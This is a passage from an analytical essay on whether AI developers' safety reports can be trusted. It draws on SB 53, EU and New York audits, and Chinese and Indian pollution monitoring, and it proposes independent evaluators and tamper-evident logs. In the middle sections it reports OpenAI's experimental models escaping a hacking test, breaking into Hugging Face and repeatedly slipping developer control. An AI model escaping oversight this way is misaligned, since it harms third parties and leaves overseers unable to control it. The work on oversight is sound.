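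A dispute about OpenAI shows how vague wording can protect a developer. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against the model acting on its own, because OpenAI had classified the model as highly capable at cyberattacks. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests suggested this one could not. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it had complied with the law.

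The ambiguous passage dates from April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law, so OpenAI did not write it to avoid the law's fines. It still had the predicted effect, because a more precise sentence would have made the allegation easier to prove or dismiss. But the watchdog could make a specific allegation only because OpenAI had published its framework and the model's classification.

### Prediction 3, results on the safe side: supported in hiring, doubtful for frontier models

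The third prediction was that test results would cluster just on the safe side of thresholds. New York's hiring audits offer some support. Auditors calculate an *impact ratio* by dividing one group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If software selects 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination.

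Wright and colleagues found that nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, but employers could also have produced this result, without altering any figures, by leaving unfavorable audits unpublished. Suppose ten employers commission audits, and five get ratios below 0.8. Those five decide that the law doesn't cover their software because it only advises human recruiters, so they publish nothing. The public sees only the five audits with good results.

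Frontier developers cannot hide results this way as easily, because they must publish a report with each new model. Several have announced that a model had reached a dangerous level, or might have. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI made a similar decision about its ChatGPT agent two months later, and later gave GPT-5.3-Codex a "high" rating for cyberattacks.

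These announcements are only partial evidence against the prediction. In each case the company added safeguards and released the model anyway. A company has much less reason to avoid a threshold that requires some engineering work than one that would stop a release. The harder test will come when a framework requires a company to withhold a profitable model. Outsiders will then need to repeat the company's tests to know whether its results are accurate.

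### Prediction 4, unreported incidents: no test yet

The fourth prediction was that developers would report fewer incidents than outsiders detect. The best-known incident of 2026 seems at first to confirm it. In July, OpenAI's experimental models escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said days later that its models were responsible, according to KQED.

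California's law did not require OpenAI to report the attack, according to the state. A senior official at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The table compares the attack with the law's definition of a critical safety incident. The first three rows are based on Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), and the last is based on the law.

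| What California counts | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that causes death or injury | No known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, such as more than $1 billion of damage | No known harm on this scale |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody is known to have been hurt |
| A model deceiving its developer to evade controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable, but the state did not treat the attack as reportable |

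OpenAI's conduct is not evidence for the prediction, because the prediction covers only incidents that the law requires developers to report. The case does reveal a gap in the law. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. If none of those incidents injured anyone or otherwise met the law's definition of a reportable incident, the state's first annual summary, due from January 2027, could omit them all and still be accurate.

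The rules are broader in Europe. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable under the EU's law but that future incidents may not be. Reports to the European authorities are confidential, so the public cannot easily check whether companies file them.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' computers. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. A broader definition would not fix this problem, because a reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident is of little use if the company isn't watching for incidents.

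*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI proposed extending SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, which would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. This requirement might not cover another incident alleged in the complaint, in which OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to the company's own critical systems, although OpenAI also asked for better protection of internal security controls.

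The proposal is to OpenAI's credit, but it came after the attack was public and would bind its competitors too. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blames the gap on Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of the original, broader bill, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

### The attorney general's case

Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The complaint's caption cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Nuisance law lets a court order OpenAI to change how it tests models, whereas SB 53 punishes reporting failures with fines.

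The complaint accuses OpenAI of making misleading public statements about its safeguards and monitoring, and of giving investigators too little information. Bonta's office says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office to share information (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). He also said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Other companies did disclose similar incidents, but this does not rebut the accusation that OpenAI's assurances were misleading.

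### Prediction 5, distortion under commercial pressure: anecdotes only

The fifth prediction was that reports would get worse when developers rushed to compete. Several events from the year before SB 53 took effect fit this prediction. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its safety documentation until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking an international commitment, while Google said it was meeting its public commitments. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient.

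Bonta makes the same argument about the Hugging Face attack, which he blames on a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. But he has to persuade a court, and companies also make mistakes when they are not in a hurry. Nobody appears to have compared a company's reports on rushed releases with its reports on unhurried ones. The cases also concern late reporting and short tests, which could make a report less informative without making any of it false.

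### Prediction 6, missing objections: almost no evidence

The last prediction was that compliance reports would record fewer objections than employees had. The complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress would lead to a catastrophic loss of control very soon. They gave this warning outside the company's compliance reports. We don't know whether OpenAI's internal risk assessments record similar concerns, because the summaries it sends to the state are confidential.

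The startup that Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied is a small example of what such documents can omit. Its compliance work produced a list of actions and a 12-month plan, neither of which showed that seven of the eight participants thought governance requirements competed with product quality for limited time and resources. Their answers also suggest that staff will express doubts when asked, even by the company's own governance officer, although it is much safer to say that paperwork takes time than that a model is too dangerous to release.

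### False reports and thin reports

So far, most of the problems that researchers have found in AI reporting are thin or missing reports rather than false ones. A thin report may be entirely accurate but gives readers too little to judge what happened, while a false report contains something untrue, such as a record of steel that a factory never made.

The largest sample comes from *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026), a search of the description pages of more than four million models, datasets and applications on Hugging Face. Only 1,394 pages, about one in 3,000, mentioned the EU AI Act in a relevant way. Of these, about 1,130 contained a statement about compliance or responsibility, typically a sentence or a paragraph long. Some statements said that a model complied, and others said that compliance was up to the user. Few explained what anyone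 had done to comply.

As in New York, the missing information on the other pages is hard to interpret. Many belong to hobbyists or small projects with few or no duties under the Act. Free, open models are also exempt from some documentation requirements unless they are among the most powerful. But publishers may misjudge the exemptions. One claimed that its model was not covered because it was trained with too little computing power, but the figure it cited comes from non-binding guidance, not the Act.

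Users of the site rarely alleged breaches of the Act. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found 15 discussions that did, and the same person had started ten of them. Other users reported that person as a spammer in three cases, and owners of the models or datasets hid two of the discussions.

One plausible reason thin reports are more common than false ones is that an AI developer can usually leave out an unwelcome result or describe it vaguely. Soviet managers had to report a specific quantity, so those who fell short had to admit it or lie. SB 53 also gives a company that wants to look safe good reason to say little, because a materially false statement about catastrophic risk can bring a fine, whereas a vague one might not.

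But the small number of proven falsehoods may also reflect how few people have checked. A researcher can show that a report is thin just by reading it, but needs access to the company's logs, test results or staff to show that it is false. When the comptroller's auditors checked 32 New York employers more carefully, the number of suspected violations rose from one to at least 17.

### When disclosure worked

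Some developers have disclosed embarrassing incidents without a legal order. OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, although the state said the law did not require a report. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to Constantin, and ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) describes other AI companies following OpenAI's example. These companies may have found their incidents only after the attack prompted them to look, or they may have already known and waited until another company had received the worst of the publicity.

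Companies have also changed their conduct after disclosures. Constantin reports that OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules because of the escapes. The prospect of regulation also had some effect in Europe. In one discussion that Mojica-Hanke and colleagues collected, the owner of the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 said it had officially retired them, partly to prepare for the AI Act. The startup's new logs let its developers trace exactly what had gone wrong when a customer reported an error, though the team had wanted such a tool anyway.

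Hugging Face, the victim, gave the first public account of the attack within days, whereas Soviet buyers usually kept quiet about missing goods. OpenAI's own monitoring had missed the attack, so without Hugging Face's warning, OpenAI might have had nothing to disclose.

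## Checks that do not depend on the reporter

Hugging Face could report the attack without relying on OpenAI's monitoring or its willingness to talk. Regulators and head offices can set up similar independent sources in advance, so that they don't have to wait for a victim to complain. In the padding model, such a source makes a gap harder to hide, because the liar has to tamper with a second record or win over another person. It also raises the expected fine, because the liar is more likely to be caught.

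### Going around the reporter

China's leaders have tried to obtain figures before local officials can change them. Gao's *Bypass the Lying Mouths* (2016) describes "bypassing strategies", in which the authority that needs a figure collects the raw data itself instead of waiting for each level of government to report to the next. Since 2012, for example, larger companies have sent their output figures online to the national statistics bureau.

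Suppose a factory's true output is 100, and the factory and the three levels of government above it each add 3 percent to the figure they report. The central government then receives a figure of about 113. If it collects the figure directly from the factory, it receives 103.

The factory can still lie, and local officials can pressure it before it reports. In 2013 the statistics bureau publicised the case of Henglan, a town in Guangdong province where officials had filled in companies' figures for them. Gao accepts that bypassing local officials cannot guarantee the quality of some kinds of data, but expects it to improve the most important information about local governments over time.

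For air pollution, the central government could replace the first reporter with a machine. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared pollution readings from just before and just after Chinese cities switched to automatic monitors, which they did on different days. Reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, immediately rose by 35 percent and stayed higher. If the new readings were right, the old ones had left out about a quarter of the pollution. People also began searching online more often for face masks and air filters, which suggests the earlier figures had led them to protect themselves too little.

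Automation made it harder to change a reading after the machine had taken it, but city environmental bureaus still maintained the machines. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes how local officials sprayed water near the sensors to lower the readings. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers and sometimes removed it when the readings became too low to believe.

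In 2016 the environment ministry handed nearly 1,500 monitoring stations to six private firms. It chose and paid the firms, and gave each one cities scattered across several provinces so that none would get too close to local officials. But the cities could offer the firms other work. Fisman and colleagues found that the chance of a city awarding a contract to the firm that ran its monitors rose by 16.6 percentage points after the reform, from a base of 12.5 percent. The increase occurred only in cities whose leaders were young enough for promotion.

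After a city signed such a contract, its stations reported less pollution, but satellite estimates did not change. Local authorities also took less action against polluters within 15 kilometres of a station. The contracts undid roughly 65 to 130 percent of the reform's improvement in the cities that signed them. The size of the effect is uncertain because those cities tended to be more polluted than others. It is harder to find an innocent explanation for the difference between the station and satellite readings.

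Satellite readings were useful as a second source because no city could influence them. They are too imprecise to replace readings from ground stations, which they match only loosely.

### Changing who pays the auditor

The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which describes an experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there had been required to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. The factories chose the auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average. This was well below the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors probably skipped some of them.

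The researchers studied all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put about half of them under a new system for two years. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
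- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Each part prevents a problem that the others don't. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would get more business. If nobody repeated the readings, an assigned auditor could take both the fee and a bribe. If the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring, even an honest auditor would have a reason to skip the work.

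The researchers also repeated readings at plants that had stayed in the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the repeat readings showed that 59 percent of the plants were above it. The auditors' figures also clustered just under the limit. The table shows the share of particle readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit.

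| | Auditors' reports | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old system | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80 percent. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported violations more often under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

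About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group inflated the difference, and when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

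The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or power to about 10 percent of the plants. Honest audits might have changed much less if it had only sent letters.

The experiment tested the four parts together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Some evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped, because the pollution they reported jumped when the bonuses began. But the bonuses began at the same time for everyone under the new system, so another change at that time could have caused the jump.

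### Figures that bunch under a limit

A regulator that cannot repeat the measurements can still look for signs of manipulation in the reported figures. In the 2000s, Chinese cities reported a daily air pollution index, and officials counted a day at or below 100 as a "blue-sky day". A city received the full 20 points for air quality in its annual assessment if 85 percent of its days qualified. Below that target, each extra blue-sky day was worth about 0.1 points. A city could therefore gain by reporting a 101 as a 99, which would be much harder to notice than reporting a 180 as a 99.

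The results could be blatant. In Chengdu in 2007, 52 days fell just under the cut-off and none just over it, according to Time's *More Sketchy Pollution Numbers*.

Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, tested for such gaps in ten years of confidential daily data. The test estimates how common readings are just below the cut-off (*f*⁻) and just above it (*f*⁺), and calculates

θ = ln *f*⁺ − ln *f*⁻.

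If readings are equally common just below and just above the cut-off, θ is zero. If there are 40 days with readings just below the cut-off for every 20 just above it, θ is ln(20/40), or about −0.69. The more negative θ is, the sharper the drop at the cut-off.

Honest efforts to reduce pollution should not produce a sudden drop in the number of readings just above 100. A city can have more clean days by closing factories for a week, but weather also affects the air, so the city cannot reliably get a reading of 99 instead of 101. Its readings would fall as a group, and some would still be just above 100.

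The test has to use measured pollution rather than the index, because the index formula can itself create a jump at the cut-off of 100. For sulphur dioxide, one index point just below 100 covers 0.002 milligrams per cubic metre, while one just above covers about 0.006. Even if every report were honest, each index point just above the cut-off would therefore contain roughly three times as many days as each point just below it.

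Ghanem and Zhang found a suspicious drop in PM10 readings in 61 cities, or 55 percent of those they tested. Chance alone would produce about six. Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing were among the 61, but Shanghai was not. The researchers found no similar pattern for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which rarely decided whether a day qualified, so cities had little reason to change those figures. Suspicious readings were more common on clear days with little wind, when residents were less likely to notice that the air was bad.

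*A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) estimates that between 4 and 16.8 percent of the blue-sky days Beijing reported each year were false, about 208 days over the decade.

A city could escape the test by subtracting the same amount from every reading, which would move the whole pattern down without leaving a gap at the cut-off. Ghanem and Zhang thought this unlikely, because cities had to report every day without knowing what their readings would be for the rest of the decade. A city could also discard its worst hours by claiming the equipment had failed, since a valid daily PM10 average needed only 12 hours of readings.

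### Why this test is weak for AI developers

Air pollution researchers had thousands of readings from each city, but AI safety reports contain far fewer results. If five developers each release three models a year and test each model for four dangerous skills, they produce 60 results. If one in ten is close to a threshold, only six can reveal bunching.

If honest results near a threshold are equally likely to fall on either side, all six will fall on the safe side by chance about 1.6 percent of the time, and five or more will do so about 11 percent of the time. Under the usual 5 percent standard, the test therefore raises an alarm only if all six are on the safe side.

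If developers manipulated half of the results that would have landed just over the threshold, 75 percent of results near it would fall on the safe side. The chance that all six results would fall there is 0.75⁶, or about 18 percent, so the test would miss the manipulation more than four times out of five. With 100 results near the threshold, the test would almost always detect the manipulation, but collecting that many would take about 17 years.

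Real results would be even less informative, because developers use different tests, change their thresholds, and release models that resemble earlier ones. Companies also convert test scores into risk levels such as "high". This conversion can create or hide a gap, as the formula for the air pollution index did.

However, direct inspection is easier when there are few developers. Suppose a developer promised 400 tests and skipped 20. An inspector who asks for the original records of 20 randomly chosen tests has about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one skipped test. Checking 50 raises the chance to about 94 percent. A regulator could do this at all five companies every year.

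### Who should choose the evaluators

An outside evaluator with deep access can look at what a published report leaves out, such as test logs, early versions of a model and internal messages, and can talk to the staff who ran the tests. The evaluator can also repeat a test with more attempts or better tools. A developer that wants to hide a result then has to deceive the evaluator or hire a lenient one.

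Under Illinois's law, developers hire their own auditors, as factories did in Gujarat before the experiment. The results may be better because AI companies have more valuable reputations than textile plants. But as in Gujarat, an auditor who reports bad news risks losing the client, and AI auditors have only a few potential clients.

An evaluator that needs access from a developer depends on that developer even if it isn't paid. METR, the nonprofit that ran the programmer trial, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. OpenAI gave METR unusually deep access, including to records of the model's reasoning, but required its own communications and legal staff to approve METR's report before publication, a condition METR disclosed. An evaluator that refused this condition might have learned much less, but one that accepts such terms may avoid making criticisms the developer would want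 to remove.

A state could copy most of the Gujarat system by choosing the evaluator for each developer, paying from a common fund and having a second team repeat some of the tests. New York already charges large developers for the cost of its supervisory office, so it would not need a new kind of funding. Evaluators would also need a legal right of access, or a developer could punish a critical evaluator by denying it further access.

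In China, the ministry paid the air monitoring firms, but cities still won them over with other contracts. AI developers could likewise offer evaluators consulting work, free computing power or jobs. A state could ban such deals for several years after an evaluation, but the ban would make evaluation work less attractive. Fisman and colleagues suggest that China may have avoided a similar ban because firms might then not have bid for the monitoring work.

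The shortage of experts makes the problem worse. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, enough to assign them at random. Far fewer people know how to test the most advanced AI models, and many of them have worked for a developer or might want to. A strict ban on past ties could leave a regulator with independent evaluators who don't know what to look for.

### Logs and outside witnesses

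An evaluator who arrives after the tests can check only the records that still exist. Secure logs make those records hard to change later. A computer adds a short code, called a *hash*, to each entry. It calculates the hash from the entry's contents and the previous hash, so changing an old entry changes every hash after it. If the developer sends the latest hash to the regulator each day, an inspector can later tell whether anyone has rewritten the log.

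The codes don't reveal the log's contents, so the developer can keep them secret until an inspector has a reason to look. Logs would also make it harder for the developer to run a test three times and report only the lowest score, if it had to record its test plan in advance and log every run.

But a secure log also preserves any false entries. A developer could also run a test on a computer that isn't connected to the log, and this might come to light only if an employee reported it. Inspectors could compare the log with the bills for computing power, since a large test missing from the log would still use electricity and processors.

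Somebody also has to read the logs, which the Chinese device maker's headquarters did not do before lowering its target. Inspectors could not read them all by hand, so they would need software to search them and people to examine a random sample.

A regulator could get a separate record of incidents by letting victims and other companies report to it directly. This would work like China's bypassing strategies. For example, a cloud provider might notice an AI agent breaking into its customers' accounts before the agent's developer did. If the provider reported this, the regulator could ask the developer why it had sent no report.

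Outside witnesses miss anything that stays inside the developer's systems, and a victim may not know that an AI model caused the harm. Some may also keep quiet, as Soviet buyers did, because they buy the developer's services or sell to it. Outside reports are therefore much more useful for finding incidents that developers failed to report than for showing that there were none.

### Measuring results instead of use

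A head office that orders staff to adopt AI can often measure the effect without asking them about it. Suppose a company has 40 branches that handle customer complaints. It gives an AI assistant to 20 of them, chosen at random, and compares how long customers in the two groups wait for a solution and how many complain again. Filler queries from employees don't affect this comparison.

They can still affect the results in other ways. If managers reward short waits, staff may close complaints before solving them, just as English hospitals kept patients in ambulances to meet a waiting-time target. Counting repeat complaints helps catch this. The comparison also takes time, and 40 branches may be too few to detect a small benefit. It works best if nobody's bonus depends on the result, because people then have little reason to distort it.

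Precautions against severe AI risks are harder to judge by results. If a disaster has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, a developer with no precautions still has a 98 percent chance of getting through the year without one, so a single safe year shows little about whether precautions work. Regulators have to rely on substitutes, such as how often independent experts can break a model's safeguards, how quickly a developer notices a model's staged escape, and whether the developer can shut a model down when an inspector asks.

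### The proposals of late 2026

Several proposals would give governments more of these checks. On 10 November, Singer and colleagues urged California to strengthen its ability to evaluate AI, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and prepare for *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI fully automates the research that produces better AI. They argue that early decisions about which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports will shape the state's oversight for years.

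California's government went further eight days later, two days after the attorney general sued OpenAI. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a new state report recommends four main changes:

- The state would set minimum safety standards, where SB 53 lets developers write their own frameworks.
- Developers would need independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment.
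- They would have to report more incidents and have verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could limit recursive self-improvement.

The first change would address the objection that auditors check companies only against their own promises. The second would cover models that developers use internally or have not yet released, including experimental ones like those that attacked Hugging Face. These are recommendations that the legislature would have to enact.

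California has passed two laws that could help. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. Governor Gavin Newsom has told state agencies to implement both quickly. A register can exclude auditors who break the rules, but Gujarat's regulator could withdraw auditors' certificates for false reports, and most of the system was still corrupt. How California checks auditors' work, and who pays for it, will probably matter more than the register.

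Congress is also considering government evaluators. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of them law, that would establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would station government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would have access without depending on a developer's fees.

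America's nuclear regulator stations inspectors at power plants and limits how long each one can stay, so that they don't become too close to the staff. AI evaluators would need similar limits, and salaries high enough that they aren't all hoping for a job at the company they inspect.

### Cost and secrecy

Better checks cost more. The new audits in Gujarat cost nearly twice as much as the old ones, but the old ones had produced mostly false information. If a team of ten AI evaluators cost $5 million a year for each developer, that would be 1 percent of revenue for a company that just meets the states' $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. Delaying a release for the evaluation could cost a developer more than the fee, especially if a rival is about to release a model.

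Secrecy is a more serious problem. Evaluators with deep access could leak a model's weights or instructions for making a weapon, so they may have to work on the developer's premises and keep many of their findings confidential. The public then has to trust the evaluator instead of the developer. Repeat tests by a second team would also help here, because a regulator could publish how often the two teams disagreed without revealing the dangerous details.

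### When audits become rituals

More auditing can also produce more paperwork without telling anyone more about the work being audited. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described how audits spread through British public life in the 1980s and 1990s, from hospitals to universities, and argued that they often served to reassure people. Because inspecting the work was expensive and required expertise, auditors checked whether an organisation had a system for checking its own work. A university could satisfy them by documenting how it reviewed its teaching, even if the teaching was bad.

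Power identified two ways auditing can go wrong. In the first, which resembles Meyer and Rowan's decoupling, a special office produces the documents while everyone else carries on as before. In the second, the audit changes the work itself, and people start to choose tasks because they leave good records. A safety researcher might then run a standard test that is easy to document and put off an open-ended search for unfamiliar dangers.

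Power argues that failed audits rarely discredit auditing. After a scandal, people usually blame the particular auditor or the rules and call for more audits. Good audits are also hard to tell from bad ones, because both normally end with a clean report.

The experiment in Gujarat partly supports this criticism and partly answers it. Under the old system, audits had become a formality, and the regulator barely read them. They became informative when engineers repeated the measurements at the same chimneys and pipes, which also showed how often each auditor was wrong. A regulator could test AI auditors in a similar way, by planting a known weakness in a test model or secretly removing a record from a practice log, and seeing whether the audit team finds the problem.
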